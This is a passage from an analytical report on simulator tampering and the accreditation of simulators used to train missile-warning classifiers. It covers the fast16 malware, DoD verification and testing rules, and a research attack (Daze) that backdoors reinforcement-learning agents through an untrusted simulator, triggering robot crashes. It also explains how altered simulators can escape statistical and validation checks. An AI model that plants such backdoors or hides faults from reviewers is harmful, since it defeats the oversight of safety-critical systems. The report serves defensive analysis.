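None of these sources is a victim's account, so everything about the effect on the engineers is inferred from the code. Albright thinks they would have wasted time and lost morale trying to fix a problem that did not exist. He strongly doubts that the false results affected a real device. Before anyone had confirmed the targets, SentinelLABS had raised the possibility of catastrophic damage to equipment.

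Analysts disagree on whether the tampering made a design look worse or better. In Zero Day's account, engineers saw figures that were too low and concluded that their design had failed. Reversemode concludes from the same code that the lower values fed into later steps and made the simulated design perform better than a real one could. Symantec's test shows that such a side effect is possible, but Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or just anomalies.

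If Reversemode is right, the public may already have seen a falsified result. In 2018, Israel's prime minister showed a video of what he presented as an Iranian weapons simulation. The video came from LS-DYNA's display software. Reversemode's author took measurements from the video and found a result that seemed too good for the design and matched one of fast16's end levels. The malware has several end levels, which makes a match with one of them less striking. The author, who is not a physicist, does not claim to be qualified to settle the matter.

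### Who built it and for whom

The clue to fast16's origin comes from a 2017 leak, in which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One file listed components that NSA operators might find on a target's computer, some of them belonging to friendly operations. SentinelLABS reports that the entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". The entry suggests that the NSA knew of fast16 and did not want its operators to interfere with it, but it does not identify the builder.

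SentinelLABS also found traces of an old-fashioned version-control system for source code, which it associates with long-serving government or military programmers. Zero Day reports evidence that the United States, Israel or another ally was responsible. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls the malware "probably US in origin", which is an opinion and not a forensic finding. Given the knowledge required, the most plausible builder is a state or a state-backed team, but no one has proven which state.

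The evidence about the target is similarly circumstantial. Zero Day writes that nuclear experts are certain it was Iran, but in the same article Albright does not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. His institute's analysis, which Homeland Security Newswire republished as *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, is also more cautious and calls Iran "a credible target". Albright says academic publications place both programs in Iran at the time, so the case against Iran having been the target is weak.

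Published accounts also date fast16 differently relative to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, because they count from different events. SentinelLABS puts fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet's discovery, and Symantec puts it about two years before Stuxnet's first use. Zero Day counts from Stuxnet's development and treats the two programs as contemporary, because preparations for Stuxnet had begun by November 2005.

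### An altered simulator that planted a backdoor

Whoever built fast16 altered simulators that other people had written. In the experiment that Rathbun, Lin and colleagues at Northeastern University report in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), the attacker writes the simulator. They studied reinforcement learning, in which software called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of its surroundings and chooses an action. The simulator calculates what happens next, and the agent receives a reward based on the outcome. Training makes the agent more likely to choose actions that increase its total reward.

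The researchers assumed an attacker who releases a simulator for others to use. The attacker can change what the simulator returns, but doesn't know what task the victim will train for and can't see or change the rewards. The lack of access to rewards is realistic because many developers calculate them in their own code. Earlier attacks in this field needed that access, and some required malware on the victim's training computer.

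In their attack, named Daze, the simulator shows the agent a trigger, such as a particular object, on rare occasions during training. If the agent responds with the action the attacker wants, training continues normally. Otherwise, the simulator briefly ignores the agent's choices and carries out random actions, which usually bring poor rewards. The agent gradually learns to take the attacker's action whenever the trigger appears. Unlike Fast16, which falsified the physics, Daze keeps the simulated physics correct and breaks only the connection between the agent's choices and what happens in the simulation.

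Rathbun and colleagues also prove a result about tasks in which acting at random is never the best policy, which include almost anything a robot might do. In such tasks, any agent that is optimal in the altered simulator always obeys the trigger, and also performs as well as possible in the unaltered simulator when no trigger is present. Real training only approximates the optimal agent, so the proof does not establish how well the attack works in practice.

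The table gives the main results for agents that control movement. Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher are standard tasks with simulated bodies. The researchers built the other two tasks. In Intersection, a wheeled robot must wait for another robot before crossing, and in Waiter, a robot must carry a ball on a plate to a table. The success rate is how often the agent's action came close to the attacker's choice when the trigger was present. The last two columns give the average total reward without the trigger; higher is better.

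| Task | Success rate | Reward after altered training | Reward after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

All these figures come from simulation, including those for the two robot tasks. The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps. The simulator replaced the agent's actions with random ones in a further 0.2 to 2.3%, depending on the task. In four Atari games, a trigger in 0.3% of steps was enough for success rates between 97.6% and 99.9%.

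Ordinary performance fell by 11% in Waiter and 6% in Half Cheetah, and rose in Hopper. Rewards varied so much between training runs that these differences may be due to chance. A victim who tested the agent without the trigger would therefore have had little reason to be suspicious. An earlier attack, SleeperNets, had a higher success rate on Intersection, 99.8%, but it cut the ordinary reward by a third, from 238.4 to 158.6, which is much easier to notice.

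The attack's success rate depended on the attacker's settings and on how the victim trained the agent. With the weakest settings, the rate on Hopper was only about 25 to 40%. With a different training algorithm, the rate on the Atari game Breakout was 74.1%, and raising it to 90.1% required a trigger in 1% of steps. The triggers also differed in realism. For the three simulated bodies, the trigger was an extra flag in the data. The Atari games used a checkerboard in the corner of the screen, and the robot tasks used a plus-shaped object in front of the camera.

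Rathbun and colleagues then moved the trained agents onto physical robots with depth cameras and hung a foam plus shape from the ceiling. In the recorded runs, the robot at the intersection waited its turn when the shape was absent, but drove forward and hit the other robot when the shape was present. The waiter robot turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The researchers believe this was the first time a backdoor of this kind had caused harmful behaviour in a real robot.

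The researchers support their claims about the physical robots with video and plots of the robots' speeds, but they report no success rate. They also made the real rooms very similar to the simulated ones, with nearly the same dimensions and flat walls to hide background objects. The runs show that the backdoor can survive the move from simulation to reality, but how often it would survive in a less controlled place is unknown.

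### How far the results apply to missile classifiers

A missile classifier usually learns by the supervised method described earlier, so Daze would not work on it as it stands. The attack depends on the agent's actions having consequences during training, and a classifier takes no actions. But a launch simulator supplies the image and usually the label for each training example, so an attacker who altered it could influence both. This could plausibly plant a backdoor in a classifier, though Rathbun and colleagues did not test it.

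A trigger would also have to appear in the real sensor's data. Producing a chosen pattern in an infrared satellite's image at the moment of a launch would be much harder than hanging a foam shape in front of a robot.

Fast16 is closer to missile warning in one respect, because it changed calculated physical quantities of the kind used in training images. In the earlier threshold example, a fast16-style reduction in brightness would cause more false alarms, which operators tend to notice, while an increase would cause more misses.

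Specialists studying one design looked at the output of the simulators that fast16 targeted, and they may have seen that something was wrong. A developer who generates 10,000 synthetic launches will probably not examine each one, and training software does not check whether a plume's brightness agrees with its temperature.

### Altering a simulator and altering stored examples

An attacker could also poison the training data directly by changing stored images or labels. Altering the simulator supposedly has three advantages over this, though the evidence for them is uneven: the labels stay consistent, every new dataset carries the fault, and a search for odd examples may find nothing.

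If an attacker relabels stored images of missile launches as forest fires, a reviewer can find the mismatch by looking at the images or comparing the labels with the simulator's log. If the simulator instead calculates the wrong brightness for missile type A, the log, file name and label still correctly record that the operator asked for type A. Fast16 similarly changed the results and left the user's settings alone. Daze also leaves the rewards consistent, because the victim's code calculates them from what happened in the simulation. Rathbun and colleagues argue that rewards are easy to check for tampering, which makes an attack that leaves them alone harder to catch.

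However, the label can be right while the physics is inconsistent. Symantec's point about experts applies here. If an attacker lowers a plume's brightness at one wavelength but not its temperature or its brightness at other wavelengths, a reviewer who checks only the labels will miss the fault, but someone who checks the relationships between these values may find it.

The best-supported claim is that an altered simulator also corrupts new datasets. A developer who finds a few bad examples in storage can delete them and run the simulator again, but if the simulator itself has been altered, the new run brings the fault back. Rathbun and colleagues trained five agents from scratch for each task, and the average success rate was above 90% in all five tasks in the table. Those tasks used runs of two million steps, so a trigger in 1% of steps would appear about 20,000 times. Starting again with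 new random numbers changes when the triggers appear but hardly changes how many.

Fast16 would also have produced the same kind of error on every run that met its conditions. But the fault was in the infected computer, not the simulator's original code, so a clean computer on a different network would have given correct results. Switching to a build that the malware did not recognise would also have avoided the error, until the attackers added rules for that build. A synthetic dataset that never met the conditions would have been unaffected.

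Some developers generate data during training instead of keeping a fixed dataset. Camus and colleagues, for example, generated a new ground surface each time the training procedure used a radar image. Unless someone saves the generated images, an investigator may later lack the faulty examples that a stored dataset would have preserved.

Whether a search would find odd examples depends on how the attacker spreads the change. One common search calculates how far each value lies from the average, in standard deviations:

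z = (x − x̄)/s,

where x is the brightness of one plume, x̄ the average brightness and s the standard deviation. Suppose an attacker halves the brightness of 100 images in a stored set of 10,000. If the original average was 100 and the standard deviation 10, a typical altered image would lie about 4.4 standard deviations below the new average. In an untouched set following a normal distribution, even one value that low would be unusual. Now suppose that an altered simulator reduces every plume to 90% of its correct brightness. The value, the average and the standard deviation all fall by the same factor, so

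(0.9x − 0.9x̄)/(0.9s) = (x − x̄)/s.

This search will find nothing, because no image has become more unusual than it was. A comparison with live data could reveal the change, just as it could an accidental error of the same size.

Both fast16 and Daze act only in particular circumstances rather than uniformly, so a dataset would contain altered and unaltered examples, and a search might separate them. Rathbun and colleagues accept that Daze's altered images may look obvious on their own, but argue that an attacker could hide them among the distortions, such as noise and faulty-sensor effects, that developers add on purpose in domain randomisation. They also point out that some developers run hundreds or thousands of simulations at once, which makes inspection difficult. Both arguments are plausible, but the researchers did not test whether anyone could detect the attack, with or without the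 disguise.

An attacker therefore has to trade one risk of detection for another. Changing every example is hard to detect from the dataset alone, but comparison with real measurements can reveal it. If only a few examples are changed, the dataset may pass that comparison, but someone could find the altered examples among the rest. Fast16 reduced the risk of exposure through real measurements by acting where its victims had few of them. Missile developers also have few.

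Altering a simulator usually takes more knowledge than relabelling files. Vikram Thakur, Symantec's technical director, told Zero Day that the expertise and effort behind fast16 were "massive". But an altered simulator can affect more data, because one simulator can supply many datasets and several companies may use the same one. The award abstract that called the PRA Toolkit the industry's "gold standard" suggests that infrared simulation for missile warning may have such a shared tool. An employee or supplier who works on a shared simulator already has much of the knowledge that fast16's builders needed, and would not have to break in.

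None of this shows that anyone has tampered with a missile-warning simulator. The published analyses of fast16 name only engineering programs as targets, and Symantec does not know whether a modern version of the malware exists. But a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that no simulator has been tampered with. Someone uploaded a copy of fast16 to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service, in October 2017. A SentinelOne researcher found it in 2019, and he and a colleague could not work out what it did until they used AI to help analyse it. When SentinelLABS published its report in 2026, only one of VirusTotal's scanning engines flagged the main program as malicious, and with limited confidence. Outside researchers can't examine a classified simulator the way they examined fast16, and a government that found tampering in one would have good reason to keep the discovery secret.

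## What the Defense Department requires before a simulator is trusted

The US Defense Department decides whether to rely on a simulator through verification, validation and accreditation. Verification means checking that the simulator does what its developer specified. Validation means checking how accurately it represents the real world for a stated use. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulator is acceptable for that use. *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, an older guide from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), explains the first two with a program that is supposed to add two numbers. A tester verifies the program by confirming that it adds two numbers, and validates it by confirming that the sum is correct.

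The Department of Defense sets its general policy in Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, which took effect in September 2024. Its detailed procedures for simulators that support operational tests are in Manual 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation*, which followed in December. Its templates for the paperwork are in MIL-STD-3022, *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulations* (2008).

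The official copy of the instruction had no amendments as of November 2025, and the manual had none as of April 2025, though the Department may have changed either since. The standard has one listed change, from April 2012. The manual still cites the 2009 edition of the instruction, which the Department had replaced three months before it issued the manual.

All three documents are public, but there is no public account of how missile-warning programs apply them or of whether anyone has accredited a simulator for making training data.

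### Which simulators the rules cover

The instruction applies to simulators and "associated data" that support the Department's "processes, products, and decisions", including simulators that contractors develop or use on its behalf. The Department must verify and validate them throughout their life cycles and accredit them for a specific intended use. The instruction very probably covers a simulator that makes training data for a missile-warning classifier, because the simulator helps build a product that helps people make decisions.

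The instruction's wording leaves some room for argument because it does not define "associated data". The phrase clearly covers a simulator's inputs, such as a threat representation, but may not cover the synthetic images the simulator produces. A company that trains a classifier on its own simulator and sells only the finished software could also argue that it never used the simulator on the Department's behalf.

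The manual applies more narrowly, to simulators that deliver, or support the delivery of, "results for record in lieu of required live data" for operational or live-fire tests. In an operational test, typical military users try a system under realistic combat conditions. The manual's parent document, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines results for record as simulator results that stand in for test data when officials evaluate a system for an acquisition decision.

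On a plain reading of these definitions, the manual does not cover a simulator that only makes training data, because its output shapes the classifier but is not counted as a test result. If testers also use the simulator to produce launches for the classifier's operational test, the manual covers it for that purpose. This is an interpretation, not an official ruling. The words "support the delivery" could be read more broadly, since a classifier's test results depend on its training. However, the manual's stated purpose is to cover simulators critical to test objectives, which favours the narrower reading.

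The manual contains most of the firm requirements, such as statistical comparison with live data, so the developer of a simulator used only for training could satisfy the instruction by doing much less. Even where the manual applies, it does not forbid testing a classifier on launches from the same simulator that produced its training data. The Department has separate rules for testing AI systems.

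### Who makes each decision

Several officials share authority over a simulator. The table combines the instruction's general roles with the manual's roles for operational tests.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a simulator represents foreign forces accurately | Director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) |
| Whether a shared simulator represents American forces accurately | Head of the military department or agency that owns those forces |
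| How to represent terrain | Director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency |
| How to verify and validate the simulator | The simulator's manager, in coordination with the test agency |
| What standard the simulator must meet, and whether it has met it | The military department's operational test agency |
| Whether a program under DOT&E oversight has an adequate simulation strategy | DOT&E |

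A single synthetic image can involve most of these people. For a foreign missile seen from an American satellite, DIA has the final say on the missile, the Department of the Air Force on the satellite, and the geospatial agency on the ground below. None of the three is clearly responsible for the general physics that connects missile, satellite and ground, such as how strongly alumina droplets radiate. Checking that physics probably falls to the simulator's manager.

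DIA's role is especially important for missile warning because the threat representation affects every launch the simulator produces. The instruction calls DIA's director the "final validation authority" for foreign forces but doesn't explain how DIA should reach its judgement or how much live data it needs. DIA's own analysts may also have written the description it validates, which would be hard to avoid because few people outside intelligence have the evidence to judge a foreign missile.

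Under the older DOT&E guide, a second office, DOT&E's Threat Resource Activity, approved the validation reports for threat representations used in tests. The test agencies then accredited those representations for their own use. The manual cancelled the policy memoranda that much of that guide was based on, and it mentions neither DIA nor the Threat Resource Activity. The Threat Resource Activity's review may continue under other rules.

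The military departments also write their own guidance. The Air Force's *Verification, Validation and Accreditation (VV&A)* (2020) is more than four years older than the current instruction. It applies to the regular Air Force, the Reserve and the Air National Guard, but does not list the Space Force, which operates the warning satellites. The Space Force may follow it anyway or have its own rules. Hettema, Nartatez and Henry (2024), in *DoD Instruction 5000.97*, counted 709 military policies that mentioned modelling and simulation in April 2023, 33 of them from the Space Force. They also report that the Department's simulation steering committee had not met for more than three years. The Department has since cancelled the directive that established the committee.

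### Setting the intended use and the pass mark

The process begins with the intended use, which the Department of Defense instruction defines as a detailed statement of the problem a user wants to solve, how the user will apply the simulator, and what kind of output it will produce. "Simulating missile launches" would be too vague. An invented example for missile warning is "to compute infrared images of solid-fuel launches in daylight, using Monte Carlo sampling, for training a classifier that separates launches from fires."

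A simulator can be good enough for one use and not for another. An engineer checking whether a satellite can detect a plume mainly needs the right brightness. A classifier can learn from any detail in an image, so a training simulator also needs realistic noise, backgrounds and differences between wavelengths. The older DOT&E guide required a new accreditation for each new use, although testers could reuse earlier evidence. The manual requires them to check whether earlier work complies with its procedures and is relevant to the new use.

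Next, the operational test agency writes an accreditation plan with the criteria that the simulator must meet, including how much uncertainty is acceptable. The manual requires this plan at the beginning of the process, which makes it harder to choose criteria that suit the results. The manual sets no numerical criteria, such as a rule that a simulated plume must be within 10% of the measured brightness. A single figure would hardly suit every simulator, so the strength of the process depends on the people who set the criteria.

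The simulator's manager then prepares a verification and validation plan, which must list the quantities to compare with live data, the conditions to vary, and any omitted conditions that could significantly affect the results. For the imaginary solid-fuel rocket, the quantities might be brightness in two wavelength bands and burnout time, and the conditions might include altitude, viewing angle and cloud.

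### Verifying the simulator and comparing it with live data

Verification can catch a programmer's mistake, such as a wrong unit or a missing term in an equation, but not an error in the specification. For example, if the specification gives the wrong refractive index for alumina, a program that uses that value passes verification. Tampering like fast16's can also go undetected, because it leaves the source code intact and alters only the runs that meet certain conditions.

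For validation, which relies mainly on live data, the Department of Defense manual requires measurements that testers can compare directly with the simulator's runs. The conditions must match and cover as much of the intended range as possible. The manual recommends building up evidence from components to the whole system. If a full-scale test isn't possible, testers may split the simulator into parts and validate each part and the connections between them. For a plume simulator, they could check the gas data in a laboratory, the motor on a test stand, and the sensor during a space launch, but the combined simulator could still be wrong for a missile whose propellant nobody has measured.

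Averages can hide errors. Suppose a simulated plume is 20% too bright at low altitude and 20% too dim at high altitude. With equal numbers of measurements at each, the average error is zero. The DOT&E guide lists this kind of averaging as a common pitfall, along with relying only on data from the middle of a system's operating range.

The manual also bars testers from validating a simulator with data that its developers used "to create, fit, or train it". Agreement with those data would prove little. New data from the same range of conditions may also fail to expose an error. The simulator of O'Hagan's imaginary machine left out friction, but after fitting it was almost exactly right at some levels of effort within the measured range, so new measurements at those levels would have agreed with it. Measurements well outside the range would have exposed the missing friction.

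The ban is hard to follow when launches are scarce. Suppose analysts have observed 12 flights of a foreign missile and use four to fit the simulator, leaving eight for validation. The manual also requires developers to keep refining simulators with new live data, and once they have used those eight flights for refinement, they have none left to validate the new version. Developers can partly avoid this by recording a prediction before each flight, which makes every flight a fair test of the existing version, but they still need later flights to validate the refined one.

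### When there are no live data

The manual requires testers to collect live data in a way that minimizes extrapolation beyond the measured conditions, but does not forbid it. Where no live data exist, testers can study how sensitive the simulator's output is to its inputs, compare the simulator with a more detailed one, or ask experts to review it. They may also use physical laws to extend a result from measured to unmeasured conditions, provided they understand the simulator's limitations and estimate the uncertainty.

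These alternatives are reasonable, but each has a weakness for missile warning. A sensitivity study can show that brightness depends strongly on propellant, but not which propellant a foreign missile uses. A more detailed simulator may share its threat representation with the simulator being tested, and the experts may be the people who wrote the simulator being tested.

Under the manual, missing live data "may prevent" accreditation for some conditions, which leaves the decision to the test agency. That decision is difficult for a large intercontinental attack, because strictly requiring live data would rule out simulation where testers need it most. If the agency accepts the simulator, the reports must state its assumptions and limitations and estimate the uncertainty.

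### Uncertainty, accreditation and records

The manual requires uncertainty quantification, while the instruction lists it as one of several "supplemental methods" that can help an accreditation decision. This is probably the largest practical difference between the two documents for a simulator that only makes training data.

Reports under the manual must cover both statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, and systematic uncertainty, which doesn't. Testers must estimate both even if they can't compare the simulator with live data, and the manual allows rough calculations from educated guesses. These estimates can only include errors that someone has thought of. If analysts believe an exhaust temperature is accurate to within 2%, they can calculate how much a 2% error would affect the results, but that won't account for an insider having changed the temperature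 by 5%.

The operational test agency decides whether to accredit a simulator after verification and validation are complete. For programs under DOT&E's oversight, the agency must decide before any simulator runs that count as test results, unless DOT&E grants a waiver. DOT&E also independently analyses the validation evidence and simulator results. The instruction requires accreditation for a simulator used only to generate training data, but doesn't specify whether it must come before the developer trains the classifier.

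The instruction sets out a minimum record for every simulator. It includes:

- the version, intended use and accreditation criteria;
- the sources and dates of the data;
- the people or organisations responsible, and when they did the work;
- the results, assumptions, limitations and risks;
- the accreditation decision and who made it.

MIL-STD-3022 organises this information into an accreditation plan, a verification and validation plan, and a report on each. In *Standardized Documentation for Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2008), Charlow, Broyles and colleagues, who had contributed to the standard, describe software that lets people enter information common to several documents only once. According to a study they quote, the standard was needed because older simulators often lacked formal records, which made it hard to establish their original purpose or where their data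 came from.

The documents differ on whether the templates are compulsory. The standard states that documentation "shall" follow them, according to an extract on the website of PPI, an engineering training company. The instruction only recommends using them as far as practicable. The manual requires the standard's outline for verification and validation plans, so the requirement is again weaker for a simulator outside the manual's scope.

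### How many live launches a comparison needs

The manual requires planners to work out in advance how much live data they need, for example with a power analysis. This calculation gives the smallest number of measurements that is likely to reveal an error of a chosen size. The manual sets neither the size of the error nor the required chance of finding it. A common convention is an 80% chance of detecting a real bias (80% power) and a 5% chance of flagging an accurate simulator (the 5% level). The number of measured launches is then

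n = ((1.96 + 0.84)σ/b)²,

where b is the simulator's bias and σ is the standard deviation of the live measurements. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The formula assumes that the launches are independent, that σ is known, and that the tester has run the simulator often enough to know its average precisely.

| Bias to detect, in standard deviations | Measured launches needed |
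|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 126 |
| 0.1 | 785 |

Detecting a bias half as large takes roughly four times as many launches. With eight launches, testers have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of about one standard deviation, but only a 29% chance of detecting half of one. A bias of half a standard deviation still matters, because it more than doubled the miss rate in the earlier threshold example. Testers need about 34 launches instead of 32 to detect a bias of that size if they have to estimate σ from the same launches.

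Failing to find a bias is also different from showing that there isn't one. Suppose eight launches have exactly the same average brightness as the simulator predicted. The 95% confidence interval for the bias is still

0 ± 1.96σ/√8 = ±0.69σ.

The result is therefore compatible with a bias larger than half a standard deviation. A criterion of "no significant difference" would be easier to pass with fewer launches. A better criterion would require the whole interval to lie within an acceptable limit, so that a simulator could not pass merely because testers had little data. The manual's requirement to define acceptable uncertainty allows that approach but does not prescribe it.

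More launches are needed if the bias may differ between conditions. Testing three altitude bands in two kinds of weather requires six comparisons, or 192 launches at 32 each. Six tests at the 5% level would also wrongly flag an accurate simulator about 26% of the time. Tightening each test to keep the overall rate near 5% raises the requirement to 49 launches per condition, or 294 in total. A foreign missile that has flown a dozen times can't provide enough data for even one condition. The manual allows non-statistical methods when data are limited, as long as planners justify the sample size.

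### Faults that appear only in rare conditions

The power calculation assumes that a bias affects every launch. A fault may instead be active only in certain conditions, as with fast16. Suppose it affects 1% of the conditions in which the simulator will run, and testers choose 32 conditions at random. The chance that none of their checks meets the fault is

0.99³² ≈ 72%.

With eight checks the chance is 92%. Testers would need 299 checks for a 95% chance of meeting the fault at least once.

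Testers might still not notice the fault. If it makes the plume one standard deviation too dim in one of the 32 launches, the average changes by only 1/32 of a standard deviation. That launch would not look unusual by itself either, because about one launch in six is at least that dim by chance. Testers would recognise the fault only if it were much larger or if they had another reason to examine that launch.

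The manual recommends "space-filling" designs, which spread test points across the range of conditions instead of choosing them at random. These designs prevent large gaps but are only slightly more likely than random ones to find a small fault. For example, suppose only altitude matters and the fault occupies a single band covering 1% of the altitude range. With 32 evenly spaced test points and a random starting point, the chance that one lands in the band is 32%, compared with 28% for 32 random points. When several conditions vary at once, the same number of points covers the range more thinly.

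Both calculations also assume that the fault's location is independent of the choice of checks. That may be reasonable for an accident, but someone who tampers with a simulator can place the fault in conditions for which no live data exist. Comparisons with live data will then miss it, whether there are 32 or 3,200.

### What the rules say about protection

The documents contain several safeguards against unauthorised or careless changes. The instruction requires records to identify the version of the simulator and its associated data. The manual requires a version control plan and, where several simulators work together, a plan for tracking which versions and settings are in use throughout their life. Program managers must also keep access, storage and data management secure.

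The parent instruction adds rules for test data. Data protection must include authentication and access control, and program staff must record every data processing step. A data authentication group reviews live data and simulator results for completeness, accuracy and anomalies. Staff must then mark the data that pass, keep them separate and leave them unchanged. This would make it harder to alter stored examples after the review, but it would not stop a simulator from producing wrong examples beforehand.

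The instruction defines data quality as "correctness, timeliness, accuracy, completeness, relevance, and accessibility". This definition doesn't mention integrity, which in computer security means that nobody has changed the data without permission. Correctness partly covers this, since a falsified brightness is incorrect, but a reviewer checks correctness by comparing a value with what it should be. To check integrity, the reviewer confirms that the value is still the one someone approved, which is possible even when nobody knows the true brightness, as with much of the data on a foreign missile.

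Neither the instruction nor the manual requires testers to consider whether someone may have deliberately altered the simulator. The manual does mention an adversary, but as someone who might read the reports, so staff must prevent the disclosure of any that reveal a weakness an enemy could exploit. The parent instruction requires operational tests to include cyberattacks and threats to stored data where relevant, but those tests evaluate the military system. The instruction does not explicitly extend them to the simulators that generate the system's training data.

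A version number is also weak evidence against tampering, because an altered program can carry the same number as the approved one. Neither the instruction nor the manual requires anyone to confirm that the program running is identical to the one the test agency accredited. The manual makes one manager responsible for a simulator's development, verification, validation and configuration. The test agency and DOT&E provide independent review, but much of the evidence they examine comes from that manager's team.

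Other Department rules may fill some of these gaps. The parent instruction requires program managers to follow the Department's general cybersecurity policy when they set up data repositories, and that policy presumably also applies to the computers that run the simulators. A classified network would keep out many attackers, though not an employee or supplier with legitimate access. But the accreditation record does not have to include evidence from cybersecurity checks, so an official could accredit a simulator without seeing any.

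## What the rules for testing military AI add

A classifier trained on an accredited simulator's output must still pass its own tests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, governs operational and live-fire tests of military systems that use AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, the usual way to train a classifier, and covers systems bought through the ordinary acquisition process and some bought outside it, such as the missile defense system. It would very probably cover a missile-warning classifier, although no public document describes how a warning program has applied it.

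The manual excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types" until test procedures for them mature, so it would not cover an agent like the ones Rathbun and colleagues trained in their altered simulator. If a warning system used a classifier to detect launches and generative AI to write the alerts, the manual would cover only the classifier. The Department's general rules for operational testing would presumably still apply to the excluded software.

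### Four kinds of dataset

The manual divides a classifier's data into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the classifier | Developers and testers | Real data, synthetic data or both |
| Validation | Tuning the training settings | Developers and testers | Same population as the training data |
| Test | Assessing the trained classifier | Developers and testers | May be the same population again |
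| Independent test | Judging performance in realistic operations | Testers only | Real data, synthetic data or both |

Developers use the validation dataset to choose settings such as how far each training step changes the weights. This is unrelated to validating a simulator.

Since the first three sets can all come from one source, good scores on them may show only that the classifier has learned that source. The independent test dataset, the stricter check, must have "no common instance" with the other sets, represent realistic operations and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It must also use existing scenarios, such as those the Department writes for defense planning. Testers should enlarge it over time.

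The program manager appoints a "trusted agent" to help the test organisations maintain the test data. One passage of the manual tells testers to share the "test datasets" with developers, while another tells them to withhold the "test datasets". The definitions suggest that the second passage refers to the independent set.

### How one simulator can supply both the training and the test

The manual allows both the training data and the independent test dataset to be entirely synthetic, and it doesn't require them to come from different simulators. Running the same simulator with new random values for the missile and the sensor noise produces a new launch, which satisfies the rule that the two datasets share no instances.

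The following invented case uses the figures from the earlier threshold example.

1. A simulator makes plumes 20% too bright. A developer computes 10,000 launches with it and divides them into training, validation and test datasets.
2. The developer sets the classifier's threshold at 1.5, and the classifier misses 6.7% of the launches in the test dataset.
3. The test agency wants to include a large attack, for which no live data exist. It computes 2,000 new launches with the same simulator and keeps them from the developer.
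4. The classifier misses 6.7% of those as well, so it appears to work on data it has never seen.
5. Real launches are dimmer, and the classifier misses 15.9% of them.

Everyone in this example followed the manual's dataset rules. The main safeguard is accreditation, which the manual requires for simulators that support an evaluation. But testers need about 32 measured launches to have a good chance of finding a bias of this size, and they may not have that many.

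Tampering can also affect the labels, because a simulator often produces those too. If an altered simulator labels one rare kind of launch "no launch", the classifier learns that answer and the test marks it as correct. Testers could expose the mismatch by taking labels from the scenario they requested instead of from the simulator's output.

Testing with a second simulator avoids errors in the first one's equations, but not errors in a threat representation that both simulators use. The instruction to use existing planning scenarios could make a shared representation more likely if developers and testers get their missile descriptions from the same intelligence analysts. This is an inference, since the scenarios are classified.

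### Provisions that reduce the risk

The independent test dataset must contain out-of-distribution examples, which are unlike those the classifier trained on. Suppose the testers add simulated launches with an average score of 2.5 instead of 3. The classifier misses 15.9% of them, so the testers learn that dimmer plumes would cause serious trouble, but not that real plumes are dimmer. They also have to think of varying the brightness. If they only added launches from new sites or on steeper trajectories, those would be out-of-distribution too, but every plume would still be 20% too bright.

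Test plans must clearly define which data in the test are real and which are synthetic. This helps most if testers also report a separate score for each, which the manual does not require. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 launches in the independent test dataset are live. The overall miss rate is

0.95 × 6.7% + 0.05 × 15.9% = 7.1%,

which hardly differs from the 6.7% that the simulator predicts. Scored separately, the live launches would produce about 16 misses where the testers expected about seven. The next table gives the chance that testers would notice, if they investigate whenever the number of misses is too high to be a likely accident. It assumes that the live launches are independent of each other.

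| Live launches | Misses that prompt an investigation | Chance if the simulator is right | Chance if the real miss rate is 15.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or more | 4% | 39% |
| 100 | 12 or more | 4% | 89% |

The manual also requires the test strategy to include data cards, short documents describing a dataset's sources, collection and labelling methods, and intended use. If the cards for the training and test data listed the simulator, its version and the threat representation, readers could easily see when the two datasets shared them. The manual doesn't specify those entries, and another passage calls for data cards only "as necessary".

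Test plans must also describe how the training and validation data relate to the test data, for example how they differ in provenance (where the data came from). This provision is the most relevant to a shared simulator, because an accurate plan would disclose the sharing. But the manual does not forbid sharing a simulator if the plan discloses it. Provenance records are also less useful against tampering, since the card for data from an altered simulator would probably list the approved version.

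Testers have to define what makes a test adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real environment. New launches from the same simulator can differ substantially from the training data, but establishing how closely they match the real environment requires live data.

Testers have a right to see the training data and the classifier's technical specifications. Under the manual, test organisations should also help shape contracts to get access to the developer's datasets, trained weights and computing environment. The manual doesn't mention the simulator that produced the training data, so unless "computing environment" includes it, testers might be able to inspect 10,000 synthetic images but not rerun the program that made them.

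After a system enters service, test organisations must support monitoring, detect changes in the incoming data promptly and help operators return to an earlier version if necessary. For missile warning, monitoring would reveal extra false alarms much sooner than misses, because a rare type of launch might not appear for years.

### Simulators that only make training data

The accreditation requirement applies to simulators that "complement the live data" in an evaluation. This clearly includes a simulator that computes launches for the independent test dataset, but probably not one that computes only training launches, for the reasons given in the previous section.

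The manual gives the example of live, virtual and constructive environments, which combine real equipment, people operating simulators and computer-generated forces. It expects developers and testers to use them throughout development, testing and user training. A developer who made training images in such an environment would be using a simulator that the test agency had accredited for evaluation, not for producing training data. The manual directs this accreditation to focus on how faithfully the environment represents the American system's performance and "environmental considerations". It doesn't mention the threat, though simulating the foreign missile faithfully matters at least as much for missile warning.

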